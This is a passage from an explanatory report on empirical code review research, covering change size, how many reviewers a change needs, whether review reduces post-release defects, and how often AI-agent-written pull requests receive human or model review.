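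Most changes today are much smaller than any of these limits. Sadowski and colleagues reported a median of 24 changed lines at Google. Rigby and Bird found medians of 44 lines at both AMD and Android and 78 at Chromium OS, compared with 263 for the inspections at Lucent. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs about 7 minutes for Google's median change, 23 for Chromium OS's and 79 for Lucent's. A rule against reviewing more than 200 lines at a time therefore affects only the longest changes at Google, AMD, Android and Chromium OS. Later sections discuss other reasons to keep changes small, such as shorter waits and more useful comments.

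A change can also be hard to review because it mixes unrelated work, such as a bug fix and a reorganisation of the surrounding code. Researchers call this a tangled change. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested whether splitting such a change helps. The 28 participants, who were professional developers and graduate students, each added three features to a small Java version of Pac-Man to learn the code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and moved a method that all the enemies shared into their common parent class. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the two parts separately. The researchers had planted three functional defects and recorded the participants' screens. They kept GitHub's default file order.

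Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. Those with the single pull request reported 20 of a possible 42, and those with the split version reported 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one participant found the third defect. The median review took about 14 minutes for the single version and 13 for the split one, and both groups understood the purpose of the change equally well. Splitting did reduce false alarms, from six to one. Reviewers with the split version also looked up more of the surrounding code. They suggested 19 improvements, compared with seven from the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

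The drop in false alarms is the only clear gain, and it depends on six comments. The researchers ran several statistical tests without correcting for their number, so a p-value of 0.03 is modest evidence. The experiment doesn't test SmartBear's size limit, because the unsplit change was already well under 200 lines. Reviewers in both groups read 400 to 500 lines an hour and missed more than half of the planted defects, which fits the idea that time per line matters. Di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when changes were untangled. Splitting a tangled change is still sensible, if only to spare the author some mistaken objections, but there is little evidence that it helps reviewers find more bugs.

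### What it costs to read 800 lines

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs four hours to read an 800-line change, which SmartBear's time limit would break into at least three sittings. At 400 lines an hour, the reviewer needs two hours. The median developer at Google spends 2.6 hours a week on reviewing, according to Sadowski and colleagues, so the slower reading would take up about a week and a half of that developer's reviewing time, and the faster one about three-quarters of a week.

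If the change contains 20 defects, Paulk's regression predicts that the slower reading will catch one or two more. Whether that justifies two extra hours depends on what those defects would cost after release. It might easily do so in a billing system, but probably not in a script that one team runs once a month. Paulk also suggested weighing review time against the cost of later repairs, rather than using one reading rate everywhere.

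In 2.6 hours a week, a reviewer could read at most 520 lines at the slower speed or 1,040 at the faster one. The median developer at Google reviews about four changes a week, which comes to about 100 lines in those 2.6 hours if the changes are of median size. Multiplying medians is crude, but the result suggests that reviewers spend much of their time on tasks that don't depend on length, such as working out what a change is for, writing comments and checking the revised version. SmartBear allowed for this when it told reviewers to spend at least five minutes even on a one-line change. Ten changes of 80 lines may therefore take longer to review than one change of 800.

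### How large agent-written changes are

Studies differ on whether agents' changes are larger than people's, partly because they measure different things. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in 391 Java repositories. The agent-supported ones changed a median of 93 lines of Java and the human ones 52, though the median number of Java files was three in both groups. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that agents' pull requests touched fewer files on average than human ones in every quarter studied, but the difference was negligible. The two results are compatible, because an agent can write more lines in the same number of files or fewer.

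The choice of projects and agents also matters. Many studies use AIDev, the dataset described earlier. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for signs of five agents, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" for Codex or a line naming Claude as co-author for Claude Code (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). About 90 percent of the original 456,535 pull requests came from Codex. Researchers usually work with a subset from popular projects. In the version that *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) describes, Codex accounts for 65 percent of pull requests and Claude Code for just over 1 percent. In the Java sample, Claude Code accounts for 29 percent, and the median repository has three stars and three authors, so a typical author may be working almost alone, with nobody to insist on small changes.

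AIDev's agent-written pull requests end in mid-2025, soon after several of the agents came out. In the Java sample, 40 percent of the agent-supported pull requests were merged in the last two months of the period it covers. The Java figures therefore better reflect current practice, but they compare recent agent work with older human work. Searching for signs of agent use also misses any agent that leaves none, so some "human" pull requests were probably written with an agent's help, which would make the two groups look more alike.

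Averages can also differ greatly from medians. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot (2026) found that merged agent pull requests in AIDev contained far more commits (separately saved sets of edits) than human ones. His totals average about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one, but in the Java sample the median is two for both groups. He also found moderate differences in the number of files touched and lines deleted.

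*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without it, to separate the agent's effect from the developer's. The researchers classified by hand the purposes of 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 merged human ones. They found that 39.9 percent of the agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of the human ones.

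The most common of these combinations paired a feature, a fix or a restructuring with tests, which most reviewers want to arrive with the code. But only 18.8 percent of the agent's pull requests involved tests, so at least 21 percent combined other purposes, still well above the human figure. These labels are somewhat uncertain, since the two classifiers initially agreed on only about three-quarters of them. If these pull requests resemble the tangled change in di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers will raise more false alarms but won't necessarily miss more defects. Claude Code also writes the description of its own pull request, so SmartBear's hopeful explanation of annotated changes, that authors catch mistakes while explaining their code, doesn't apply unless the developer also rereads the code.

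The median change, at 93 lines, is still a comfortable size for one review and would take about 28 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. But half of the agent-supported pull requests in the Java sample were merged within about 36 minutes, so many reviewers would have had to start reading almost immediately to keep to that speed.

The number of agent-written changes is a bigger problem for reviewers than the length of each one. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 human-written ones in three years. If each agent-written pull request had 93 changed lines, reading all 164 at 200 lines an hour would take 76 hours, as much time as the median developer at Google spends reviewing in 29 weeks. Li and colleagues found that agents' changes altered the structure of the code less often than human ones, so they may be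 quicker to read. Even at 400 lines an hour, reading all 164 would take 38 hours.

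## How many reviewers a change needs

A reviewer can miss half of the defects in a change even when reading at a sensible speed, so teams often ask a second person to review it. This roughly doubles the reviewing effort, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many defects the second person finds that the first missed. The same is true of a third or fourth reviewer.

### Linus's law as a formula

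The best-known claim about reviewer numbers comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an account of how open-source developers work. Raymond called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Meneely's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, quotes two versions. The famous one is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The more careful one is that, with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will be understood quickly and somebody will find the fix obvious. Raymond was thinking of everyone who runs a program or works on it, a much larger group than the people who read one change.

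The law is easy to turn into a formula. Suppose each reviewer has the same probability p of noticing a given defect, and suppose reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, this gets as close to 1 as anyone likes, however small p is, which is Linus's law in its famous version. But some defects may be invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the fault only appears with data that none of them has ever seen. If these make up a share s of all defects, the expected share found is

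(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table works this out for p = 0.3 and s = 0.2. These values are only an illustration, and nobody measured them.

| Reviewers | Share of defects found | Added by the last reviewer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24 |
| 2 | 41% | 17 |
| 3 | 53% | 12 |
| 4 | 61% | 8 |

Each reviewer finds 70 percent as many new defects as the one before, and no number of reviewers will find more than 80 percent of all the defects. If each review takes an hour, the fourth reviewer finds about a third as many new defects in that hour as the first did.

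The formula also shows where the law can fail in practice. Reviewers may not be independent, s may be large, and n counts only people who read the code. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, on why damaging security flaws had survived in open-source code: "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

### The Lucent experiment

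*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested the effect of the number of reviewers by choosing that number at random. The researchers worked for 18 months with a team at Lucent that was writing a compiler for telephone-switch software, over 55,000 new lines of C++. Whenever an author finished a unit of code, about 300 lines on average, Siy randomly chose whether one, two or four other people would inspect it. He also chose the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some units went to two separate groups, and in some of those cases the author had to repair the defects the first group found before the second group met.

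Porter and colleagues held 88 inspections, 46 of them with a single group. Of those, seven had one reviewer, 26 had two and 13 had four. Groups of two and four found about the same number of defects per thousand lines, and both found more than lone reviewers. Sending the code to a second group helped only when each group was a single person, and two people reading separately did about as well as one group of two. Larger groups took more total hours of work but didn't take longer to finish an inspection. The researchers suggested that teams could cut the usual four reviewers to two without losing much.

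The comparison between one reviewer and two is stronger than the seven single-reviewer inspections would suggest. The researchers dropped the single-reviewer arrangement early in 1995 because it was doing badly, so those inspections came from the first part of the project. Inspections found more defects in code from the first few months than in later code (a median of 18 per thousand lines against 10), which should have made single reviewers look better. Yet Porter and colleagues wrote in the abstract that none of the arrangements significantly affected detection, which is hard to square with their own result for single reviewers.

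The comparison between two and four reviewers is less certain, because with only 13 inspections on one side, a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers had simulated the experiment beforehand and concluded that as few as five inspections of each kind would reveal a modest difference. But the simulated code had between 53 and 107 defects per thousand lines, while the real inspections found a median of 12, and chance affects the results more when each unit has so few defects.

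Reviewers who prepared separately hardly ever found the same defects. The median overlap was zero in groups of two and of four, so four reviewers should have found about twice as many defects as two. Porter and colleagues looked for the stage at which the larger groups lost this advantage. Members of the larger groups each found as many defects during preparation as members of pairs did, and their meetings turned up as many new ones. But the larger meetings rejected a higher proportion of the issues that reviewers had brought, and the researchers suspected that some of the rejected issues were real defects.

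If they were right, four reviewers did no better than two because of what happened in the meeting. Modern review has no meeting, so the result may not carry over, although an author who dismisses comments in a review tool could cause a similar problem. The experiment is good evidence for having a second reviewer but weak evidence against adding a third.

### Reviewer counts at Microsoft and Google

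Rigby and Bird thought the Lucent result supported their conjecture that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. The median change had two reviewers in all the company data they examined, from Microsoft, AMD and the two Google-led projects. Authors at Microsoft typically invited three or four people, and two of them took part. When more than two took part, the number of comments hardly rose, and authors did not submit more revisions.

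At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found a lower median of one reviewer per change, and changes with more reviewers drew more comments. The two studies counted reviewers differently, which may account for part of the gap between the medians but can't easily explain why extra reviewers came with extra comments at Google and not at the other company.

Neither result is strong evidence about defects. If Microsoft's reviewers had worked as separately as Lucent's, with almost no overlap, a third and fourth reviewer should have added plenty of comments. Presumably they read the earlier comments first. Some would then have stayed quiet because someone had already made their point, which is harmless, but others would have read less carefully because someone had already looked, which is a problem. Comment counts can't distinguish these effects. At Google, authors may have added reviewers to the changes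 that needed the most discussion, and those changes would have drawn more comments anyway.

On this evidence, two reviewers is a reasonable default, and one is defensible where changes are as small as Google's. The claim that a third reviewer adds nothing is based on a small experiment with meetings and on counts of comments.

### Files that attract both people and vulnerabilities

Some researchers have found that code worked on by more developers tends to be worse. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested both Linus's law and the opposite worry, that too many developers make software worse, on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. They used the project's change history to count the developers who had worked on each file and compared the counts with known security vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis for the programming language PHP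 and the network analyser Wireshark, and added 18 months of newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities.

According to the dissertation, 44.4 percent of the Linux files that nine or more developers had changed in the 16 months before release turned out to have a vulnerability, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. Such files were rare, though, and accounted for fewer than one in ten of the vulnerable files. In PHP and Wireshark, vulnerable files also had more developers on average than other files.

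These studies counted the people who changed a file, which is a poor stand-in for the people who reviewed it, because each person who edits a file may introduce a mistake. In 2014, Meneely and colleagues studied review more directly, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

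Rigby and Bird noticed that risky changes at Microsoft got extra reviewers. That habit could produce the Chromium result by itself, so the result doesn't show that reviewers make code less secure. Suppose a file handling passwords starts with ten defects and gets four reviewers, who find 61 percent of them under the model from the table. About four defects remain. A file that draws a menu starts with two defects and gets one reviewer, who finds 24 percent, so about 1.5 remain. The file with four reviewers ends up with more than twice as many defects, although every one of its reviewers helped. Adjusting for file size doesn't remove the problem unless large files are the only risky ones.

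Another problem is that researchers only know about the vulnerabilities that somebody found, and a file that many people work on may have more people finding and reporting its flaws. Meneely acknowledged that some vulnerabilities go undiscovered, and called files with no known vulnerabilities "neutral" rather than safe. If more discovery explains some of the Linux result, that would be an example of Linus's law, the idea that more people looking at code find more of its bugs.

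*A Security Perspective on Code Review* reports initial evidence from Chromium that reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at finding security issues. This fits the worked example, where four reviewers find a larger share of the defects but still leave more behind. Like the other Chromium result, this one is observational, so the extra reviewers may also have known more about security. Meneely and colleagues found that files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had worked on earlier vulnerability fixes.

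### When a group is asked to review

Inviting more people can also reduce the chance that any one of them reads the change promptly, because each may assume that someone else will. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. At Meta, an author can assign a change to a whole team, for example when the change touches another team's code and the author doesn't know whom to ask.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy, which was to name an individual reviewer for changes assigned only to a team. In the spring of 2023, the researchers randomly split 12,500 authors at Meta into two equal groups. For one group, these changes went out as usual. For the other, the software also named one person, picked at random from the top three that Meta's recommendation system suggested. Naming someone cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6 percent.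 That time includes waiting for a reviewer but not the time when the author is working on the change. One developer worried that the named people would neglect other changes, but changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer.

The researchers also checked whether the named reviewers were rushing, and the time people spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the halves. That is somewhat reassuring, but they did not measure defects, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a change without noticing much. Meta needs only one acceptance before a change moves on to further testing and release, so a change assigned to a team of ten may still be read by only one person. In that case, n in the formula is 1, and the author can't judge how well anyone checked the code from the other nine names on the list.

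### The developer who set the agent its task

When an AI agent writes a change, the developer who invoked it might count as its first reviewer, since she did not write the code and can read it fresh. In the illustrative model, if she reads it line by line and a colleague then reads it too, together they find 41 percent of the defects. If she only runs the program, glances at the agent's summary and sends the change on, the colleague is the only reader and finds 24 percent. In both cases the record names one person as author and another as reviewer. Sometimes no colleague reads the change either, and a later section covers how often that happens.

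A developer who reads all of an agent's code can still miss mistakes that came from her own instructions. If she tells the agent to round each line of an invoice to the nearest cent, but the customer's contract requires rounding only the total, the code will do what she asked and any tests the agent derives from her request will pass. She will find nothing wrong, though a colleague who knows the contract might notice the mistake. A team can reasonably count her as a reviewer for coding errors, but as an author for mistakes about what the code should do. If it wants two reviewers for the second kind of mistake, it needs two people besides her.

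### What a second model adds

The colleague may also be an AI model reviewing what another model wrote. How much the second model adds as a reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. In other kinds of work, models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often when both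 were wrong. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may keep making the same errors as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others, which is closer to review. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would also have given. The effect was strongest among models from the same company.

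Results from forecasting are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3. People's errors are also somewhat correlated, so the formula is somewhat optimistic even for human reviewers.

Shared blind spots increase s in the model. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.5, again only as an illustration, two reviewers find 26 percent of the defects, hardly more than the 24 percent that one reviewer finds when s is 0.2.

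None of these studies involved code, and the way they measured agreement may make the outlook for review seem worse than it is. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, but what matters for review is how often a second model misses a defect that the first one introduced. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how different the two can be. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

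One reviewer who spots a defect is enough, provided the author can tell a real defect from a false alarm, so a majority vote is the wrong way to combine reviewers. In code, the author can often check a reported defect by writing a test that fails if it is real, whereas in law the check may take a lawyer. Several models could therefore be more useful as reviewers than as voters, though somebody would have to check more false alarms.

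Running the same model repeatedly is less promising. Suppose that the model can see half of the defects (s = 0.5) and that its passes are independent, an assumption that favors repeated passes. Ten passes find about 49 percent of the defects, and ten more add about one percentage point. Suppose instead that a person reads the change after the first ten passes. If she can see everything the model can and 30 percent of the defects it can't, and notices each with probability 0.3, she adds about five points.

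## Whether reviewed code has fewer defects after release

Reviewers find some defects and miss others, and users notice how many remain after release. The cleanest test of whether review lowers that number would be to merge changes to randomly chosen parts of a program without review for a year, then compare those parts with the rest. Few companies would want to try this, so researchers compare parts of a program that happened to get more review with parts that happened to get less.

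### Linking reviews to defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, made this comparison in three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications that run on several operating systems; VTK, which draws three-dimensional graphics; and ITK, which analyses images. They had also planned to include Android and LibreOffice, but they could match only 2 percent of Android's changes and 14 percent of LibreOffice's to a review.

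Matching worked in the other three because Gerrit adds a review identifier to the record of each merged change. The researchers grouped the changes by component, meaning a directory of source files. They measured a component's post-release defects by counting the fixes that developers recorded in the six months after a release. To find those fixes, they searched change messages for a defect number together with a word such as "bug" or "fix". The count leaves out defects that nobody fixed within six months.

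Big, busy components have more defects than small, quiet ones whatever their reviewers do. To allow for this, McIntosh and colleagues fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

post-release defects = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × churn + b₃ × prior defects + b₄ × minor authors + b₅ × review

Churn is the number of lines that developers added and removed in the six months before the release, and prior defects are those they fixed in the same period. Minor authors are people who made less than 5 percent of the component's changes (a later section covers ownership and defects). The researchers also tried measures of the code's complexity and of how widely the changes scattered across files. The coefficient b₅ estimates how defect counts differ between components that got different amounts of review but have the same values for the other variables in the equation.

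When two variables rise and fall together, as churn and the number of authors often do, a regression can't separate their effects. McIntosh and colleagues kept only one of any pair with a correlation above 0.7, then dropped variables that the remaining ones could largely predict. Much of the later dispute is about these seemingly routine decisions.

### Review coverage

Review coverage is the share of a component's changes that went through review. If developers merged 50 changes to a directory and reviewed 40 of them, its coverage is 0.8. In Qt 5.0 and VTK, components with higher coverage tended to have fewer post-release defects, and adding coverage significantly improved both regressions. Coverage had no significant effect in Qt 5.1 or ITK.

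To turn the coefficients into defect counts, the researchers varied the coverage of a hypothetical component while holding every other variable at its median. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one post-release defect when coverage fell below 0.6 and at least two when it fell below 0.06. In VTK, it predicted one when coverage fell below 0.29. The paper's headline figure of up to two extra defects comes from these predictions.

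Those counts overstate the predictions, because McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number. A prediction of 0.1 defects appears as one defect, and a prediction of 1.1 appears as two. They accurately described this as the worst case, but readers who see only the headline will probably take it for the expected case.

The Qt 5.0 estimate also depends on rather few components. Developers had reviewed 98 percent of the changes in that release, and nine in ten components had full coverage. Among the components with the most defects, the clearest cases of low coverage were nine directories in one subsystem, QtSerialPort, where coverage never exceeded 0.1. Its developers had started work before Qt adopted Gerrit, in an area of the project with lax review rules. Their code may have had more defects because nobody reviewed it, but the directories have a common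 history and could easily share some other weakness.

The researchers also reported enough counts to compare components without a regression. The table gives the share that had at least one post-release defect.

| Release | Every change reviewed | Other components | Coverage significant in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) | yes |
| Qt 5.1 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) | no |
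| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 | 9% (14 of 162) | yes |
| ITK 4.3 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) | no |

The simple comparison and the regression give different results for Qt. Full coverage looks most helpful in Qt 5.1, where a separate test on defect counts also found a significant difference, but coverage did not improve the regression for that release. This is possibly because the less-reviewed components also had more minor authors, by far the strongest predictor in that release, which left little for coverage to explain. In ITK, the fully reviewed components had defects more often, but one of the two groups had only four defective components, too few to conclude much.

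Most defective components in Qt and ITK had full review coverage, so a project can review every change and still ship defects. The researchers therefore looked at what happened during the reviews.

### Review participation

To study participation, McIntosh and colleagues kept only the components with full review coverage. They left out VTK because it had only eight such components. For each remaining component, they calculated three proportions.

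| Proportion of changes that were | Definition | Significant in | Defects predicted in an otherwise typical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-approved | only the author approved the change | Qt 5.0 | five at a proportion of 0.84 or more |
| hastily reviewed | approval came sooner than reading at 200 lines an hour would allow | Qt 5.1 | at least one from 0.1 |
| undiscussed | nobody else on the team commented (automated comments don't count) | Qt 5.0, Qt 5.1, ITK | at least two above 0.71 in both Qt releases, at least three above 0.9 in Qt 5.0 |

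The figure of up to five extra defects comes from the first row, for a component where authors approved at least 84 percent of their own changes. It is rounded up in the same way.

The hasty-review measure counts time from when the author uploads the change, because nobody records when a reviewer starts reading. If a reviewer leaves a 400-line change for two days and then approves it in a minute, the review doesn't count as hasty. The measure therefore catches only the most obvious cases, which may be why it mattered in just one release.

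Lack of discussion had the most consistent result and was significant in all three releases, but its contribution was small. The researchers removed each variable in turn and measured how much a score for the model's fit worsened. In Qt 5.0, the score worsened by 68 points without prior defects, 24 without minor authors, 11 without self-approved changes and 4 without undiscussed changes. Even in the study that people cite to show that review matters, a component's history and authorship were much better indicators of its defects than its reviews were.

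### Files and single changes

Directories are a coarse unit, and two other studies looked more closely. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) used 11,736 reviews to compare individual Qt files. Files that later had defects had been reviewed less rigorously than clean files. So had files with past defects, which is worrying, since a team would want to review those files most carefully. Yet reviewers of both defective and clean files mostly raised maintainability issues. If review reduced defects in these files, it didn't do so mainly through comments that pointed out defects.

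*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined which reviewed changes had introduced bugs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The study used a method called SZZ, which traces the lines altered by a bug fix back to the change that last modified them before the fix. By this method, 54 percent of reviewed changes had introduced a bug. The reviewers' workload and experience, and the number of people involved, were associated with whether reviewers missed a bug.

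The 54 percent figure probably overstates how often reviewers missed bugs, because a fix often alters correct lines along with the faulty one, and SZZ counts the earlier changes to all of those lines as having introduced the bug. There is also no comparable figure for unreviewed changes. Mozilla's reviewers were preventing bugs if the rate without review would have been 70 percent, but not if it would also have been 54 percent.

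### The replication

Krutauz and colleagues found that their models fitted about as well without any review measures. They had set out to repeat exactly the work of McIntosh's team, which had extended its study in 2016 to allow curved relationships and to measure reviewers' expertise. McIntosh supplied the Qt data. The replicators judged ITK too small to model reliably and didn't discuss it, but they added releases 39 to 44 of Google Chrome. Chrome, like Qt, is large and mostly written in C++, and its developers must get every change reviewed. The replicators counted a Chrome defect as post-release if someone reported it between one release and the next.

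Without the review measures, the Qt models explained 61 percent of the variation instead of 62 percent in release 5.0, and 64 percent instead of 66 percent in release 5.1. The differences in Chrome were similarly small.

The replicators were also working with the same Qt data as the original team and following its published steps, yet they ended up with different models. For Qt 5.1, the original model explained 46 percent of the variation and theirs explained 66 percent. The two teams had dropped different variables along the way:

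- In Qt 5.0, the original team had discarded prior defects as redundant. The replicators' test found that they weren't redundant, and they became an important predictor.
- The number of authors went the other way, since the original team kept it in Qt 5.0 and the replicators' test told them to drop it.
- The original team had dropped rushed reviews from its model of Qt 5.0, but in Qt 5.1 they were among the strongest predictors.
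- The length of discussion mattered in both Qt releases and hardly at all in Chrome.

This is expected when predictors overlap. Suppose the directories that many people edit also have long defect histories. A regression could then predict next year's defects nearly as well from the number of authors as from the history, and a slight difference in procedure would determine which predictor stays in the model. A review measure that overlaps with both can look important in one model and worthless in another.

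### Looking for indirect effects

Krutauz and colleagues used Bayesian networks to avoid choosing variables by hand. In a regression, there is one outcome, and every other variable is a potential cause of it. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which any variable can have an arrow to any other, and an algorithm searches for the set of arrows that best fits the data. A variable with an arrow straight to defects has a direct link. A variable that connects to defects only through other variables has an indirect link, and it adds no information about defects once those other variables are known.

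Prior defects were directly linked to post-release defects in five of the eight releases. When the researchers combined all the Qt and Chrome data, only prior defects, size and minor authors had direct links. The number of reviews affected defects only through minor authors. The team concluded that review measures have no direct effect on post-release defects.

The results for the combined network do not hold for every release. In Qt 5.0, undiscussed changes were directly linked to post-release defects. The estimated probability of a defect was 5.6 percent for a directory with no undiscussed changes and 42.3 percent for a directory with two or more. The link remained in the combined data for the two Qt releases. In Chrome 39, the direct link was with the number of reviews, and directories with more reviews were, unexpectedly, more likely to have defects. The probability was 18.3 percent for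 directories with fewer than ten reviews and 69.8 percent for those with 36 or more.

A directory gets reviewed 36 times because people keep changing it, and each change can introduce a mistake. The reviews themselves don't add defects. The Qt result has the same problem because the network used the number of undiscussed changes, which tends to be higher in directories that change more often, whereas McIntosh and colleagues had originally used the proportion.

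To build the networks, the researchers also reduced defects to yes or no and sorted every other variable into two or three levels, which could hide a weak effect of review. The algorithm can only draw arrows between the variables it has, and those don't include how hard a piece of code is to get right or how well the team tested it.

### Why correlation doesn't settle the question

At least four causal paths could connect review with defects after release:

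1. Careful review → fewer defects after release.
2. Neglected component → little discussion in review, and neglected component → more defects for other reasons.
3. Risky component → more review, and risky component → more defects.
4. Lax review in the past → more prior defects → more defects after release.

Components whose changes get little review discussion may have more defects after release because review catches defects, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the same pattern could appear even if review does nothing, because developers may have lost interest in those components. In some Qt components that kept old programs working, more than 90 percent of changes had no discussion, and McIntosh and colleagues suspected that the team's attention had moved to newer features. Developers who have lost interest in a component probably test it less as well. Requiring them to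 comment on each other's changes might not help much if nobody remembers how the code works.

Risky changes are more likely to have defects, so when they attract extra reviewers, as they did at Microsoft, this hides any benefit from review. The same effect might also explain some of the Chrome 39 result.

The fourth affects how to read the replication. A team might review carelessly for two years, so that its component enters a release with 20 prior defects instead of 10 and then has twice as many defects afterwards. A model that includes the prior defects could predict the later ones without any information about the reviews. It would show no effect of review, even though careless review caused the whole difference. Controlling for prior defects removes some of the influence of risk and neglect, but it can also remove part of the effect being studied.

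The replication shows that anyone trying to predict defects can ignore these review measures, but it doesn't show that review has no effect. A practice that nearly every component shares can't explain much of the variation between components, however useful it is, just as seat belts wouldn't explain who dies in crashes if every driver wore one.

Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who said he didn't believe that review measures could dominate the traditional ones. The traditional measures were already stronger in the 2014 results, so this takes little away from them. The causal wording of 2014 is harder to defend. The original team wrote that poor participation in review has a negative effect on quality. They admitted that confounding factors could have influenced the results, but their main response was that their conclusions were intuitive. The association in Qt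 between undiscussed changes and later defects still holds, since it appeared under both methods. The specific defect counts are much less certain, and there is little sign of the same pattern in Chrome.

### Agents' changes and who reviewed them

With agent-written changes, even coverage is hard to measure. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sampled 3,000 public GitHub repositories that had at least ten stars and contained pull requests by both agents and people. They could retrieve 2,860 of these, and collected their pull requests up to February 2026, more than 2.5 million in all. They identified agents' work from account names, branch names and similar traces, which miss some of it, as in AIDev.

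In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate for human-written pull requests, which stayed at around 14 percent throughout. The share of repositories that merged all their agents' pull requests without human review fell from 34 to 13 percent. Teams may have become more careful, or more careful teams may have started using agents, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

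Coverage here includes review by the developer who invoked the agent. The researchers also identified who took part in each merged pull request, averaging across projects so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate the results.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| only the author or invoking developer | 40.1% | 21.5% |
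| one other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The figure in the first row is higher than the monthly rates for early 2026 because it weights small and large projects equally and covers the whole period, including the months when most agent changes went unreviewed.

Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on whether the second row is read with the agent as an author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it is a separate reader, and 65.5 percent of agent pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48 percent of human ones. If the agent is a tool, that developer is checking her own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. For catching defects, the second seems safer, because a developer who joins the discussion of her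 own pull request may only have told the agent to fix a failing test.

### Why another study has the opposite sign

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, which used the AIDev dataset, found that 71.1 percent of agents' pull requests got a review, against 65.5 percent of human ones in the same repositories. But Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to get a review over most of the period they studied.

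Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. The AIDev study counts AI tools, which were the only reviewers of 41 percent of the agent pull requests in the comparison and 34.7 percent of the human ones. If those reviews are excluded, the agents' lead disappears, since a person visibly took part in 30.1 percent of agent pull requests and 30.8 percent of human ones.

The same study counts a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, even if somebody approved it. That helps explain why people appear to have taken part in review so much less often than in the newer data, where only about 14 percent of merged human pull requests lacked a human review. Agarwal and colleagues also looked only at merged pull requests and required repositories to have only ten stars instead of 100.

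The periods also differ. AIDev's agent pull requests stop in mid-2025, when teams were still merging most agent work without human review, according to Agarwal and colleagues' figures. The choice of repositories matters at least as much. Across all the popular repositories in AIDev, 61.4 percent of agent pull requests had no recorded review, but only 28.9 percent had none in the repositories that also had human pull requests for comparison. Anyone quoting a review rate for agent-written code therefore needs to say which repositories it covers and whether AI reviewers count.

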